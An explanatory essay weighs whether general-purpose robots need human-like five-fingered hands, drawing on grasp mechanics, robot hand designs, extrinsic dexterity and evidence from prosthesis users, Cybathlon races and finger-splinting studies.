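# Do general-purpose robots need a human-like, five-fingered hand?

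## What would it mean for robots to need a five-fingered hand?

A robot arm ends in a device that acts on objects, called an end effector, such as a suction cup, a pair of metal jaws or a copy of a human hand. A robot with a single job seldom needs an elaborate one. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) points out that jaws and suction cups are the usual choice in factories and robotics competitions. The disagreement is about robots that could do most of the manual work people do now. Some robot makers think such a robot must have a hand like ours, while others are working towards the same goal with two, three or four fingers.

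This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean. "Human-like" can refer to the number of fingers, their size and shape, or how many joints the robot can drive separately. Someone who says a robot "needs" such a hand may mean that no other device could do the work, or only that no other device would be as cheap or as quick to train.

### The human hand in numbers

Most human hands have five fingers. Roboticists usually count the thumb as a finger, so a hand with a thumb and three other fingers is four-fingered. The usual measure of a hand's mobility is its degrees of freedom (DoF), the number of independent ways it can move. A hinged door has one DoF, while a loose object has six because it can move along three axes and rotate around each of them.

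Each human finger, including the thumb, has four degrees of freedom, for a total of 20. The index finger, for instance, bends at three joints and also swings sideways at the knuckle. The thumb has a saddle-shaped joint at its base that moves in two directions, plus two joints that only bend. The bones inside the palm also move a little, which lets a person hollow the hand to hold water, and anatomists who include this motion count 24. Other counts fall in between. The article *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* gives "roughly 22" in one place and "roughly 21" in another, where it adds that the number depends on how you count.

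More than 30 muscles move the hand. The largest are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, so the hand can be both slim and strong. Fabisch and colleagues cite a grip force of 662 newtons for a strong man in his late twenties (the 90th percentile), about the weight of a 67-kilogram person.

However, the joints do not all move independently. *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (Xu, Mawase and Schieber, 2024) reviews experiments showing that when a person tries to move any one finger, others move too. The thumb is the most independent and the ring finger the least. Some of this coupling comes from the hand's tissue. When experimenters strapped a person's finger to a paddle and rotated it at the knuckle, the other fingers moved almost as much as when the person moved that finger themselves. But when people try to press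 with only one finger, other fingers also press, even in sideways pushes, where each muscle serves a single finger. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute much of this effect to the nervous system. The coupling is weaker for small movements, and the experiments in *Variable and Asymmetric Range of Enslaving* suggest that a finger can bend independently over a small range.

The hand is also soft, especially in the palm, and its joints give way under load. The last joint of a finger can bend backwards about 5 degrees under muscle power and about 30 degrees when pushed, so the hand can absorb knocks and mould itself to what it holds.

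The human hand also has a dense supply of nerves. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, report about 17,000 touch fibres on the palm side of each hand, packed most densely at the fingertips. The most common type, which responds only while the skin is moving, has 141 fibres per square centimetre at the fingertip and 25 in the palm. The main type that also responds to steady pressure has 70 and 10. Some sources give much higher figures, such as the 2,500 touch receptors per square centimetre in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*. These presumably count the sensory endings in the skin, and a single fibre can serve dozens of endings.

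### From suction cup to five fingers

Robot end effectors vary widely in complexity, mostly in how many ways their joints can move and how many of those movements the robot can drive separately. An actuator is the motor or other device that drives a joint. A hand with fewer actuators than joints uses linkages, tendons or springs to make several joints move together.

| End effector | Fingers | DoF | Separately driven DoF |
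|---|---|---|---|
| Suction picker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-finger gripper | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| BarrettHand | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| ISyHand | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 5 | 24 | 20 |

The suction picker has no joints and holds objects with a vacuum. Still, a team with a suction-based end effector won the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in taking goods from warehouse shelves.

A two-finger gripper has two opposed fingers that open and close, usually with one motor. It is a parallel-jaw gripper if the fingers stay parallel. The table lists a gripper that Chavan-Dafle and colleagues used in experiments. Fabisch and colleagues count two DoF for it, one per finger, but other writers would count one because the fingers move together. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* counts one for the grippers on ALOHA and YAM arms, which are common in research, so DoF counts from different sources may not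 be directly comparable.

A multi-fingered hand has three or more fingers. The BarrettHand has three fingers that bend, and two of them can also change position to face the third. Four motors drive its eight joints. A two-finger gripper mostly makes pinch grasps, in which the fingertips hold the object between them. Jointed fingers can also make a power grasp, in which they wrap around the object and press it against the palm, as people do when they grip a hammer.

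*ISyHand* (Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-fingered hand with a motor for each of its 18 joints, including two that fold the palm. The Shadow hand, which has five fingers and uses tendons as human hands do, comes about as close to the human joint count as any robot hand on the market. Hands like these can attempt in-hand manipulation, which means moving an object relative to the palm without putting it down, as a person does when picking up a pen and shifting it into position to write.

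### Three properties inside "human-like"

An anthropomorphic hand is a robot hand that copies the human hand's number of fingers, proportions and joint layout. Designers can copy these features to different degrees, and can copy some without copying the others.

Richardson and colleagues write that "human-like dexterous manipulation will be necessary" if robots are to become generally capable in places built for people. The hand they present has four fingers and is 255 millimetres long, about 50% larger than an average man's. This is consistent with their claim because they want to reproduce human skill, which doesn't include having five fingers or a human-sized hand.

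The number of fingers is also a poor guide to how many joints the robot can drive. Five-fingered hands from Inspire Robots and Psyonic, both in common use, have six driven DoF, so most of their joints follow others. DH-Robotics (2026) announced a five-fingered hand with 13. The Sharpa Wave has 22, and so does a new hand from Inspire, according to Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026). All of these could be called human-like hands, but the most complex have nearly four times as many driven DoF as the simplest.

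Size and shape are also separate questions. The LEAP hand, a low-cost research design with four fingers and 16 DoF, is about the same size as the ISyHand, but its finger joints are arranged differently from a person's. Some other four-fingered hands have no real thumb and instead use two opposing pairs of fingers.

It is hard to build a human-sized hand with many driven joints. Motors strong enough to be useful are bulky, so a hand with a motor on each joint tends to be larger than a human hand. Designers can keep the hand small by moving the motors into the forearm and running tendons to the fingers, but such hands are harder to build, maintain and control. A motor at every joint also lets a robot hand move its fingers more independently than people can, since people cannot fully separate the movements of their own fingers. In this respect, a cheaper hand with coupled joints is arguably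 more human-like.

### Three meanings of "need"

In the strongest sense, robots need a five-fingered hand if some tasks in human manual work are physically impossible with any other end effector. This claim is about mechanisms, so failures caused by a robot's lack of intelligence are not evidence for it. If a person controls the robot directly (teleoperation) and completes a task with a gripper, the claim is false for that task, however badly the same robot does on its own.

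The need for multiple fingers is also easy to overstate. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* argues that many tasks are impossible without them, and gives reorienting an object within the hand as an example. But Chavan-Dafle and colleagues achieved some movements of this kind with their one-motor gripper by pressing the held object against a fixed surface. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity, which means using gravity, the motion of the arm or contact with the surroundings to do what the fingers cannot. People use it too, for instance when they slide a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up. Even a task that cannot be done with two fingers may need fewer than five.

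A weaker claim is that a single human-like hand would cover the whole range of work at the lowest cost, even if other devices could also do everything. The comparison has to include more than the price of the hand, because a robot with simpler equipment might need a tool changer (a coupling that lets the arm swap one end effector for another), altered workplaces, or more engineering for each new task. Fabisch and colleagues motivate their review with a version of this idea, that a hand whose mechanism permits more kinds of skill should need less special effort per skill. Unlike the physical claim, this one can become true or false from year to year, as cheaper motors reduce the cost of the hand or better software makes grippers more capable.

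The remaining claim is that robots could in principle learn manual work with any capable hand, but only a human-shaped one would let them learn it soon enough to matter. Many robots now learn skills from examples, which train a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. The largest supply of examples is people using their own hands. To use it, engineers have to convert recorded hand motion into joint commands for the robot, a step called retargeting. The differences between the two bodies in shape, motion and sensing are called the embodiment gap, and the wider it is, the less directly the recordings apply. Richardson and colleagues report that the LEAP hand's unusual finger joints make it awkward to teleoperate, which is a small instance of this gap.

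Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Suppose an engineer builds a four-fingered hand of human size. She rejects the physical claim about five fingers because she thinks no factory job requires a little finger. She may still accept the learning claim about size and shape, and put the thumb, index and middle fingers where a person's would be so that recordings of human motion carry over to them. She would then discard the recorded motion of the little finger.

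Boston Dynamics has built such a hand for its humanoid robot Atlas. It is close to human size and has 13 degrees of freedom, according to the reporter 김 (2026) in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*. The journalist Губайловский writes in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* that the designers deliberately left out the little finger for simplicity and reliability. Conversely, someone could believe that a few tasks require five fingers and still not want to pay for them on every robot, if people can keep doing those tasks.

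### What counts as general-purpose

All these claims are about general-purpose manipulation, which means handling the wide and changing range of objects and tasks in human manual work without new hardware for each task. A robot that carries a fixed set of tools and swaps between them can qualify, but one that needs a new gripper whenever the product changes does not, even if its grip is completely reliable.

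Most of the evidence comes from lists of tasks that somebody chose. When Boston Dynamics still used a three-fingered hand on Atlas, its director of robot behaviour, Alberto Rodriguez, told Popular Science, in *Robot hands are becoming more human*, that "we can grasp almost anything that we throw at it". That is impressive, but the team chose the objects, and a hand that can grasp a drill may not be able to drill with it. The objection in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, that nobody sees a demo of something that doesn't work, also applies to the long record of successful demonstrations with two-finger grippers.

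The choice of test tasks matters. Suppose a robot attempts 30 tasks drawn at random from some trade and succeeds at every one. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, or about two failures a day in a job with 20 different daily tasks. If the robot's maker picked the 30 tasks, the result puts no limit on the failure rate, because the hard tasks may be the ones left out.

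The published record can also understate what a robot hand can do. Fabisch and colleagues warn that researchers rarely try everything their hand could do, so a skill missing from the literature may be one that nobody attempted. Studies also tend to report only success or failure, without measuring speed or quality, and the categories are so broad that a thumbs-up and a conversation in sign language both count as gestures. When a hand fails at a task, the cause is hard to identify. The fingers may be inadequate, the control policy may be poor, or the robot may not feel the object slipping. Having a person control the same hand can help separate these explanations, but few studies include that test.

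## How many fingers do the mechanics of holding and turning an object demand?

We can use mechanics to test whether some manual work is physically impossible with fewer than five fingers. Engineers have worked out the minimum number of contacts needed to hold an object still and the minimum number of jointed fingers needed to move one inside the hand. These minimums range from two to four, depending on the task and how soft the fingertips are.

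### Holding an object still

A fingertip can push on a surface but cannot pull on it. Without friction, it can only push at right angles to the surface. Friction lets it also push sideways, with a force no greater than the perpendicular force multiplied by the friction coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5, a finger that presses with 10 newtons can also push sideways with up to 5. The forces that the finger can apply without slipping lie inside a cone around the perpendicular, called the friction cone. At a coefficient of 0.5, the side of the cone leans about 27 degrees from its centre line.

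Carpin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping*, sort contacts by how many independent pushes and twists each can apply. A frictionless contact can apply only one, a push straight in. A hard fingertip with friction touches at a point and can also push in two sideways directions, making three. A soft fingertip flattens over a small area of the object, so it can also resist twisting on the spot, making four.

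A loose object can move in six ways, so a secure grip must resist six kinds of push and twist. A grip has force closure if the fingers can balance any combination of these while keeping every contact force inside its friction cone.

Force closure in three dimensions requires at least two soft fingertips or three hard ones. Two hard fingertips apply three force components each, which matches the object's six degrees of freedom in number. But neither fingertip can twist the object around the line that joins them, so the object can still spin on that line like a wheel on an axle. A third hard fingertip, placed off the line, stops the spin. Two soft fingertips also stop it, because each contact patch resists twisting.

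The contacts also have to be in the right places. With two soft fingertips, the line between the contacts must lie inside both friction cones. Two fingers can pinch a book by its covers, but a steep wedge pinched near its point will shoot out.

A hand can also trap an object by geometry alone, which is called form closure. Carpin and colleagues cite a result more than a century old that form closure takes at least seven frictionless contacts for a general object. One finger can touch an object in several places, so three fingers with two segments each, plus a palm, can make all seven contacts. No number of frictionless contacts will stop a smooth ball from turning in place, so practical grips usually combine geometry with some friction.

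### Moving the object with the fingers

Holding an object still is easier than moving it with the fingers. In *Articulated Hands*, Salisbury and Craig worked out what a hand needs to move an object it is already holding. They were designing a hand for Stanford University and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and they required that the fingers be able to move the object slightly in any of the six possible ways and that the object stay put when all the finger joints locked.

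They add up every freedom of motion in the joints and contacts, then subtract six for each closed loop in the mechanism. Each loop removes six because the ends of its chain of parts must meet, matching in position along three axes and in orientation around three.

Three fingers with three joints each have nine joint freedoms. Each hard fingertip stays on its spot, but the object can still rotate around that spot in three ways, which adds nine more freedoms across the three fingertips. One closed loop runs from the palm up the first finger, through the object and back down the second finger, and the third finger closes another. Each loop removes six freedoms, which leaves 9 + 9 − (2 × 6) = 6, so the fingers can move the object in all six ways. If the joints lock, the total falls by nine to −3. The object then cannot move, and the three spare constraints allow the hand to control how hard the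 fingers squeeze against one another.

Two fingers with three joints each also give six degrees of freedom, because 6 + 6 − 6 = 6. But one of those six is the object's free spin around the line between the fingertips, which no joint controls.

Salisbury and Craig compared 600 combinations of up to three fingers, with up to three joints each, and 39 met both requirements. They didn't examine hands with more fingers because they had already found designs that worked. Their study shows that three fingers are enough, but not that three are best. Each additional finger of the same kind adds three joint freedoms and three contact freedoms but closes another loop, which removes six, so the total stays at six whether the hand has four fingers, five or ten.

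But these motions are small, because the object can only go as far as the fingers can reach while the fingertips stay on the same spots. Nobody can turn a jar lid all the way round like this. Finger gaiting overcomes this limit by lifting one finger and placing it somewhere else while the others hold the object, then repeating with another finger. If it takes three hard fingertips to hold the object, gaiting requires a fourth finger.

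Soft fingertips relax this requirement in theory, because any two of three fingers might hold the object while the third moves. But three fingers evenly spaced around a ball cannot do this. When one lifts off, the line between the other two leans 30 degrees from the straight-in direction at each fingertip. That is outside the 27-degree friction cone, so the ball slips out. Uneven spacing makes the angle larger for at least one pair. Four fingers in two opposing pairs avoid the problem, because either pair can squeeze the ball from exactly opposite sides while the other moves.

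None of these arguments shows that a hand needs five fingers. A fifth finger can share the load, catch the object if another finger slips, or do a second job, such as pulling a drill's trigger, while the others hold on. These advantages may be worth having, but they grow gradually as fingers are added, and the fifth doesn't make a new kind of motion possible. Extra fingers can even limit movement. Fabisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved round objects through a larger range with two or three fingers touching them than with more.

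### A pinched drill

Force closure usually assumes that the fingers can squeeze as hard as necessary, which a real hand may not be able to do. *Robotic Grasping and Manipulation*, a survey chapter on the theory of robot hands, notes that researchers define the term differently and that its intuitive meaning includes only forces the hand can exert.

Suppose a robot pinches a 1.5 kg drill between two soft fingertips, 5 cm to one side of the drill's centre of mass. The fingertips squeeze with 50 newtons, the friction coefficient is 0.5, and each contact patch is a circle of radius 10 mm. The drill and the line between the fingertips are both level.

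The drill weighs about 15 newtons, and friction at the two patches could support 50. But gravity also twists the drill around the line between the fingertips, with a torque of 1.5 × 9.81 × 0.05, or about 0.74 newton-metres (Nm). If the pressure is uniform, each patch can resist a torque equal to two-thirds of the product of its radius, the friction coefficient and the squeezing force. That is about 0.17 Nm per patch and 0.33 Nm for both, less than half of what the robot needs. So the nose or the battery swings down, and the drill comes to rest within about 27 degrees of hanging straight below the fingers.

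This calculation slightly overstates how much twist the pinch can resist, because it ignores the sideways force from the drill's weight. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025) explains that a soft contact supplies sideways force and twisting resistance from the same friction, so using more for one leaves less for the other. Correcting for this lowers the figure from 0.33 Nm to about 0.32 Nm.

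The robot could squeeze harder, with about 110 newtons, but that might crush a more delicate object. Softer fingertips would spread over a larger area, but *Soft finger rotational stability for precision grasps* (Jang, Petrichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that soft fingers can fail by letting the object rotate out of position as well as by slipping. The robot could also pinch the drill within about 2 cm of its centre of mass, where the same grip would hold.

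A power grasp on the handle keeps the drill from swinging unless it forces the hand open. Two opposing pushes at points 8 cm apart along the handle need only about 9 newtons each to cancel the 0.74 Nm torque, and neither relies on friction. *Robotic Grasping and Manipulation* states that wrapping the hand around an object restrains it better than fingertips do, and that people use the inner parts of their hands for restraint and their fingertips for fine movement.

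The four-fingered ISyHand can hold far more in a power grasp than in a pinch. Richardson and colleagues measured a pinching force of 3.5 newtons between its thumb and index finger, and at most 5.6 newtons with the middle finger and palm also supporting the grip. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, even the stronger pinch could hold up only about 0.6 kg. In a power grasp on a bucket handle, the same hand lifted 7 kg in each of five trials, and 9 kg in the last, without failing.

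This is an argument for fingers that bend around objects and for widely spaced contacts, but a much weaker one for a particular number of fingers. A two-finger gripper with wide jaws could also hold the drill. If each jaw touched it in two places 6 cm apart, the same 50-newton squeeze could resist roughly 1.5 Nm, twice the torque that gravity applies.

### Borrowing a finger from somewhere else

The minimum finger counts for moving an object apply when only the fingers move it. A robot can also use tables, walls, gravity and its own arms, which is called extrinsic dexterity. This can greatly reduce the number of fingers it needs.

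*In-Hand Manipulation via Motion Cones* (Chavan-Dafle, Holladay and Rodriguez, 2018) describes the leading example, a gripper with one motor. The robot arm pressed the held object against fixed features, which made the object slide between the jaws without falling out. The gripper could shift the object in two directions and rotate it around the line between the fingertips, for a total of three controlled degrees of freedom. In one example, planned pushes against a single fixed surface moved a plastic block 15 mm in one direction and 13 mm in the other while turning it 45 degrees.

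It is difficult to know which pushes will work. A push at the wrong angle makes the object slip along the surface instead of moving as intended. Chavan-Dafle and colleagues calculated the set of motions for which the object would stick to the surface, and tested the prediction with 2,000 random pushes. The object did not slip in most pushes inside the predicted set, and most of the pushes that made it slip were outside the set. Their planner then found a sequence of pushes in about half a second, while one of their older methods took up to nine hours.

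However, the planner needs the object's shape and mass, the gripping force, and the friction at every contact as inputs. The test objects were flat-sided blocks of known material, weighing 62 to 202 grams. A robot clearing a kitchen table would have to estimate these inputs for each object it picked up. The timings cover only the planning, and the paper gives no success rate for complete changes of grip.

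It is also a bit generous to say that one motor does this. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robotic Hand* (2024) points out that the gripper has to be attached to a robot arm, whose motors do the pushing. The hand in that paper uses its own palm instead of an outside surface. The fingertips loosen their hold slightly and pull the object towards the palm, which pushes it outwards between them. Gravity can then bring it back.

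Gravity can also rotate an object. The swing that spoiled the grip on the drill is useful when the drill needs to hang down, and roboticists call this kind of rotation pivoting. *Reorienting Objects in 3D Space Using Pivoting* (2019) describes fingertips with a small shaft on a bearing. When the gripper squeezes lightly, the object turns freely with the shaft. Squeezing harder pushes the shaft in until the back of the fingertip meets a rough surface, which acts as a brake. The gripper can therefore switch between letting the object turn and holding it still without a second motor. But pivoting only rotates the object around one axis, the line between the fingertips.

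A robot that needs some other rotation can put the object down and pick it up differently. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on a good estimate of friction. It does require a free surface, a stable way to rest the object, and time to regrasp it. This is easy enough with a mug and a clear table, but awkward with a wet paintbrush or at the top of a ladder.

A second arm can replace the table. *Dual-Arm In-Hand Manipulation and Regrasping Using Dexterous Manipulation Graphs* (2019) uses one arm to push an object within the other arm's gripper, or to hold it while the first gripper changes its grip. The robot then needs no fixed surface in a known position, and it can control the push from both sides. However, this occupies both arms, which matters in tasks where one hand holds the work and the other holds the tool.

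Often, though, the object doesn't need to move relative to the hand. Usually only its place in the world matters, and an arm with six joints can put a gripped object in any position and orientation within its reach. A seventh joint, which human arms also have, helps the arm get around obstacles. Unlike a human wrist, a robot wrist can be designed to rotate without limit, so the robot can drive a screw all the way in without changing its grip, while a person using a plain screwdriver has to keep repositioning their fingers.

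Salisbury and Craig gave the main objection to leaving everything to the arm. The last movements in an assembly task are often smaller than 1 cm and 20 degrees, and they need the most delicate control of force. An arm built to sweep through half a metre has to move its whole mass to make them, whereas fingers are light and close to the work. Another option, which Salisbury and Craig also describe, is to fit a small motion device between the arm and the gripper. They objected that the gripper could still only hold things, so the robot would need to change tools or handle a narrower range of objects.

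### Four motors, six ways to move

Some hands keep the extra fingers but use fewer motors. Fabisch and colleagues identify three hands that have four motors each and report that all three can move an object in all six degrees of freedom. Liarokapis and Dollar built two of them, one with three fingers and one with four. Morgan and colleagues used the third, which has four fingers.

These hands work with four motors, whereas Salisbury's count gave the fingers nine joints and the actual hand used twelve motors to pull their tendons. They can use fewer because they reach some positions by a sequence of moves. Four motors can drive at most four independent motions at once, so these hands cannot push an object in an arbitrary direction and twist it in an arbitrary way at the same time. Similarly, a car cannot drive sideways, but with a steering wheel and an accelerator it can manoeuvre into a parking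 space beside it.

Both groups rely on fingers that give way and settle around the object. The hand therefore needs fewer motors, but the object's motion is harder to predict from the motors alone. In *Combining Analytical Modeling and Learning to Simplify Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), Liarokapis and Dollar address this by combining a mechanical model of the hand with machine learning, which groups similar manipulation strategies and reduces them to a small set of basic movements.

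*Complex In-Hand Manipulation via Compliance-Enabled Finger Gaiting and Multi-Modal Planning* (Morgan, Hang and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-fingered hand of this type. One motor closes a pair of opposing fingers, and another rotates that pair around the centre of the palm. The other two fingers have a motor each. The hand can rotate an object around two axes, swapping it between the two pairs of fingers to keep turning it. Two axes are enough, because a turn around the first, then the second, then the first again can produce any orientation. The hand does this with no table or palm underneath the object.

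But Morgan and colleagues' hand can shift the object along only two of the three axes, because of how the motors couple the fingers. So by their own description, it controls five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the survey lists.

The hand needs no surface to push against, but it has no touch or joint-angle sensors, so it relies on a fixed external camera to track the object. The researchers trained the tracking software on a computer model of each object's shape and had to retrain the software for each new object.

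| Object | Average time | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 153 s | 5 of 5 |
| Toy truck | 112 s | 5 of 5 |
| Toy duck | 73 s | 3 of 5 |
| Bunny figure | 128 s | 2 of 5 |

A person could make most of these turns in a few seconds. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their hand was much slower than some more complex ones, although those hands turned a cube that rested on the palm, which is easier. Planning took only 7 to 14 seconds of each attempt, so faster computers would not help much. The duck's time is short because the hand could complete only a simpler sequence with the duck.

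The reliability figures come from very few attempts. Even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hand failed with the bunny because its fingers kept getting stuck behind the bunny's ears as they let go and took hold again. A fifth finger would have had to get past the ears too. A sense of touch might have helped more, because the hand could not feel that a finger had caught.

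## How much can people do with fewer fingers, a hook or a gripper?

We can work out from mechanics which grips are possible, but not how much of a day's work a simple hand can do. People who use hooks, grippers and artificial hands provide some evidence of that. They use human eyesight and planning, so their failures are more likely than a robot's to be caused by the device.

Success with a hook is stronger evidence than failure. If someone completes a task with a hook, the task doesn't require fingers, but if they fail, the cause may be the hook's shape, its lack of touch or how awkward it is to control. Success can still mislead, because most people with an artificial hand have a sound hand on the other side, which may have done the hard part.

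### Three winners of an arm race

In the Cybathlon, an international competition started by the university ETH Zurich, people with disabilities do everyday tasks with assistive devices. In its arm race, people who have lost a hand or were born without one have eight minutes to do a set of mostly household tasks. They may handle blue objects only with the prosthesis, which limits how much their other hand can help.

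A hook won the first of these races, in 2016, as Fabisch and colleagues mention, but not the next two. Capsi-Morales, Piazza and colleagues (2023) describe the first two winners in *Functional assessment of current upper limb prostheses*, and Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the third, which they built, in *HANDSON Hand*.

| Race | Winning team | Device | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DIPO Power | Hook-like gripper | Wearer's body |
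| 2020 | Maker Hand | Mechanical hand with a human shape | Wearer's body |
| 2024 | HANDSON | Two-finger gripper | Electric motor |

All three devices could only open and close, and their wearers controlled them by moving their bodies. In a body-powered prosthesis, the wearer moves a shoulder to pull a cable that runs to the hand. HANDSON replaced the cable with stretch sensors in a shoulder pad. The further the shoulder moved, the further a motor opened the gripper. Most rivals used myoelectric control, in which electrodes on the skin pick up signals from the muscles in what remains of the arm.

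The results may therefore reflect the control method more than the number of fingers. In 2016, two competitors used the same five-fingered motorised hand, the i-Limb. One used it with a single grip and was the fastest at grasping objects in different positions. The other could switch between several grips and had a motorised wrist, but was among the slowest at the clothing task. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

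The 2024 race had ten tasks, including carrying pans, pulling out a nail, screwing in a light bulb and moving marbles. The rules didn't let teams change parts of the prosthesis during the race. HANDSON's wearer, Min Xu, used one motor to close the gripper and another to rotate the wrist. In the final she scored 90 points out of 100, failing only at stacking cups, and finished with 10 seconds to spare.

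A five-fingered hand, Bionicohand, was faster. It had also scored 90 points in the qualifying round, but in the final it lost points on two tasks, guiding a loop along a bent wire without touching it and finding objects in a bag without looking. Amplitude's *Cybathlon 2024* (2024) attributes the defeat to the wire task. Min Xu found the objects in the bag using a camera at the base of the gripper's fingers. Software recognised the objects, lights showed her which way to move, and a buzzer sounded when she could close the gripper. A five-fingered hand could carry the same camera, so her success on this task is not evidence for grippers.

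The team also knew the tasks nearly two years ahead and gave each finger separate areas for heavy objects, tool handles and small items. But at the rehearsal, the clothes pegs were different from the ones in the laboratory and kept slipping until Min Xu gave up. The team fixed this by adjusting the gripper's strength and angle, but a general-purpose robot would have to handle an unfamiliar peg on its own. The team had developed the design from a gripper that finished eighth in 2020. Both versions had two fingers, so the improvement must have come from other changes, such as the wrist, the controls, the camera and the training.

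A device that wins a race also isn't necessarily useful at home. Capsi-Morales and colleagues asked trained observers to score videos of the first two races on 22 aspects of gripping, holding and releasing. Commercial motorised hands scored highest, including the i-Limb with a single grip. Two simple grippers in the 2020 race scored a grade lower, mainly because of how they held and released things. This is some evidence for hand-shaped devices, although the scores also depend on the wearer's skill. One of the two gripper teams had also brought a commercial hand but had removed its ring and little fingers because they did no work and could block the view.

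### Extra grips in the clinic and at home

*The multi-grip and standard myoelectric hand prosthesis compared* (Kerver, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) tested two types of hand on the same people, which avoids the differences between competitors. The 14 participants owned a multi-grip hand, which has five moving, jointed fingers. Each also tried a standard motorised hand, whose thumb, index and middle fingers open and close together in a single grip.

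| Test | Multi-grip hand | Standard hand |
|---|---|---|
| Moving three clothes pegs upwards | 23.8 s | 16.3 s |
| 26 timed hand tasks (score out of 100) | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Blocks moved in one minute | 17.4 | 15.1 |

Only the peg result was statistically significant, and it favoured the simpler hand. The participants had borrowed the standard hand for just a week, although 11 of the 14 had owned one before.

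However, the multi-grip hand had more grips without a better way to choose between them. Participants controlled both hands through the same two electrodes, and multi-grip hands typically need a special muscle signal, such as a double pulse, to change grip. Half of the participants changed grip in five or fewer of the 26 tasks. The study shows that extra finger motion is of little use to people who can't easily command it. A robot can send a separate command to every motor, so the same hand might be more useful on a robot.

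User surveys give mixed results on multi-grip hands. Kerver and colleagues found that owners of standard hands rated them better for grip force, sturdiness, noise, dressing and physical effort than owners of multi-grip hands rated theirs. Multi-grip hands were rated better only for holding or shaking hands. The review *Upper limb prostheses* reports no difference in test scores between the two types, but finds that after six months or more, people with multi-grip hands are more satisfied and find daily activities easier. *Usability Assessment of Body Controlled Electric Hand Prostheses* (Godfrey, Piazza and colleagues, 2021) reports that many people still prefer a body-powered hook for manual work and other harsh conditions because it is robust and reliable to control.

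At home, people often use a prosthesis without grasping anything. In *Quantifying prosthetic and intact limb use in upper limb amputees*, Spiers, Cochran and colleagues (2021) gave head-mounted cameras to eight people with one artificial arm and analysed almost 16 hours of their housework. Among those missing a hand and part of the forearm, 79% of actions with body-powered devices and 60% with myoelectric ones involved no grasp, such as pushing or steadying an object. For the sound hand, the figure was 16–19%. People didn't use multi-grip devices more than devices with a single motion.

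The main weakness of the prosthesis evidence is that most of it comes from people who still have one sound hand. Cooking dinner with a hook and a sound hand shows that a hook is useful for helping the other hand, but a robot with two grippers has no sound hand to do the difficult parts. People who use two hooks would be a better comparison, but Capsi-Morales and colleagues list only one competitor who was missing both hands.

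The home videos also show how people make up for a limited hand. In *Studying Upper-Limb Amputee Prosthesis Use to Inform Device Design*, Dollar, Spiers and colleagues (2018) counted more than 4,700 moments of extrinsic dexterity, when people got help from gravity or their surroundings, in 35 minutes of video from five people. People used gravity to keep an object still 56% more with the artificial hand than with the sound hand, for instance by letting something hang from it. They used surfaces to guide movement 74% more with the sound hand, for instance by sliding their fingers along a worktop to pick up something flat. Dollar and colleagues suggest that a movable wrist and a sense of touch would let people use surfaces this way more often with the prosthesis.

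### Splinted fingers and free wrists

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by restricting a healthy hand, which keeps its nerves and muscles. Montagnani, Controzzi and Cipriani (2015), in *Is it Finger or Wrist Dexterity That is Missing*, put splints on able-bodied people to imitate four combinations of hand and wrist. They used the same 26 timed tasks as Kerver and colleagues, including turning a door handle and picking up coins. A hand that could only open and close, on a wrist that could bend, performed about as well as a hand with free fingers on a wrist that could not bend.

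The wrist matters because it points the hand in the right direction. Without it, people have to raise an elbow or lean over to reach an object from a suitable angle. Robot arms usually have a good wrist, which gives a simple gripper on a robot an advantage over many prostheses. But the tasks mostly involve picking things up, moving them and putting them down, so they are a weak test of in-hand manipulation, where a wrist can't replace fingers as easily.

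A later splint experiment held the wrist straight and varied only how the hand could move. Ten able-bodied people scored 97.0 with their fingers free and 95.5 with the four long fingers splinted together and the thumb able to move separately. When the hand could only open and close like a claw, they scored 91.3. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant overall, but with their fingers free, people were measurably faster in tasks that used a pinch between the thumb and one or two fingertips. They also twisted their bodies less when turning a page.

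Fabisch and colleagues take this as evidence that many grasps need only a thumb and one other "virtual finger", a group of fingers that act as one. They add that in pinches, moving the fingers sideways seems to matter more than bending them separately. But four fingers splinted together make a wide, soft surface that resists twisting much better than a single narrow fingertip. The experiment therefore tests whether fingers need to move separately, not how many a hand needs. Boston Dynamics staff came closer to removing a finger when they bound two of their own together for a day.

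A healthy hand splinted into a claw scored 91, while Kerver and colleagues' participants scored about 52 on the same tasks with a standard motorised hand. The size of the gap is uncertain because the studies used different scoring formulas. But both hands could only open and close, so a lack of separate finger motions can't explain the gap. Touch and control are likelier causes, and people with numbed fingertips become clumsy even though all their fingers still move.

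Better touch and control would probably prevent many failures with artificial hands, without adding fingers. But poor touch and control may also hide the benefit of extra fingers. If so, the studies that found no benefit underestimate what those fingers could do on a well-controlled robot.

### A few grasps fill most of the day

Researchers have also recorded which grasps people use at work. For *Grasp Frequency and Usage in Daily Household and Machine Shop Tasks*, Bullock, Zheng and colleagues (2013) put head-mounted cameras on two housekeepers and two machinists and analysed 7.45 hours of video from each. Five types of grasp accounted for 80% of the time for the housekeepers, and ten accounted for 80% for the machinists. The fingertip pinches that splinting impaired most seem to be a small part of the day. An earlier count put them at about 8% of the time in housekeeping and 19% in a machinist's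 job.

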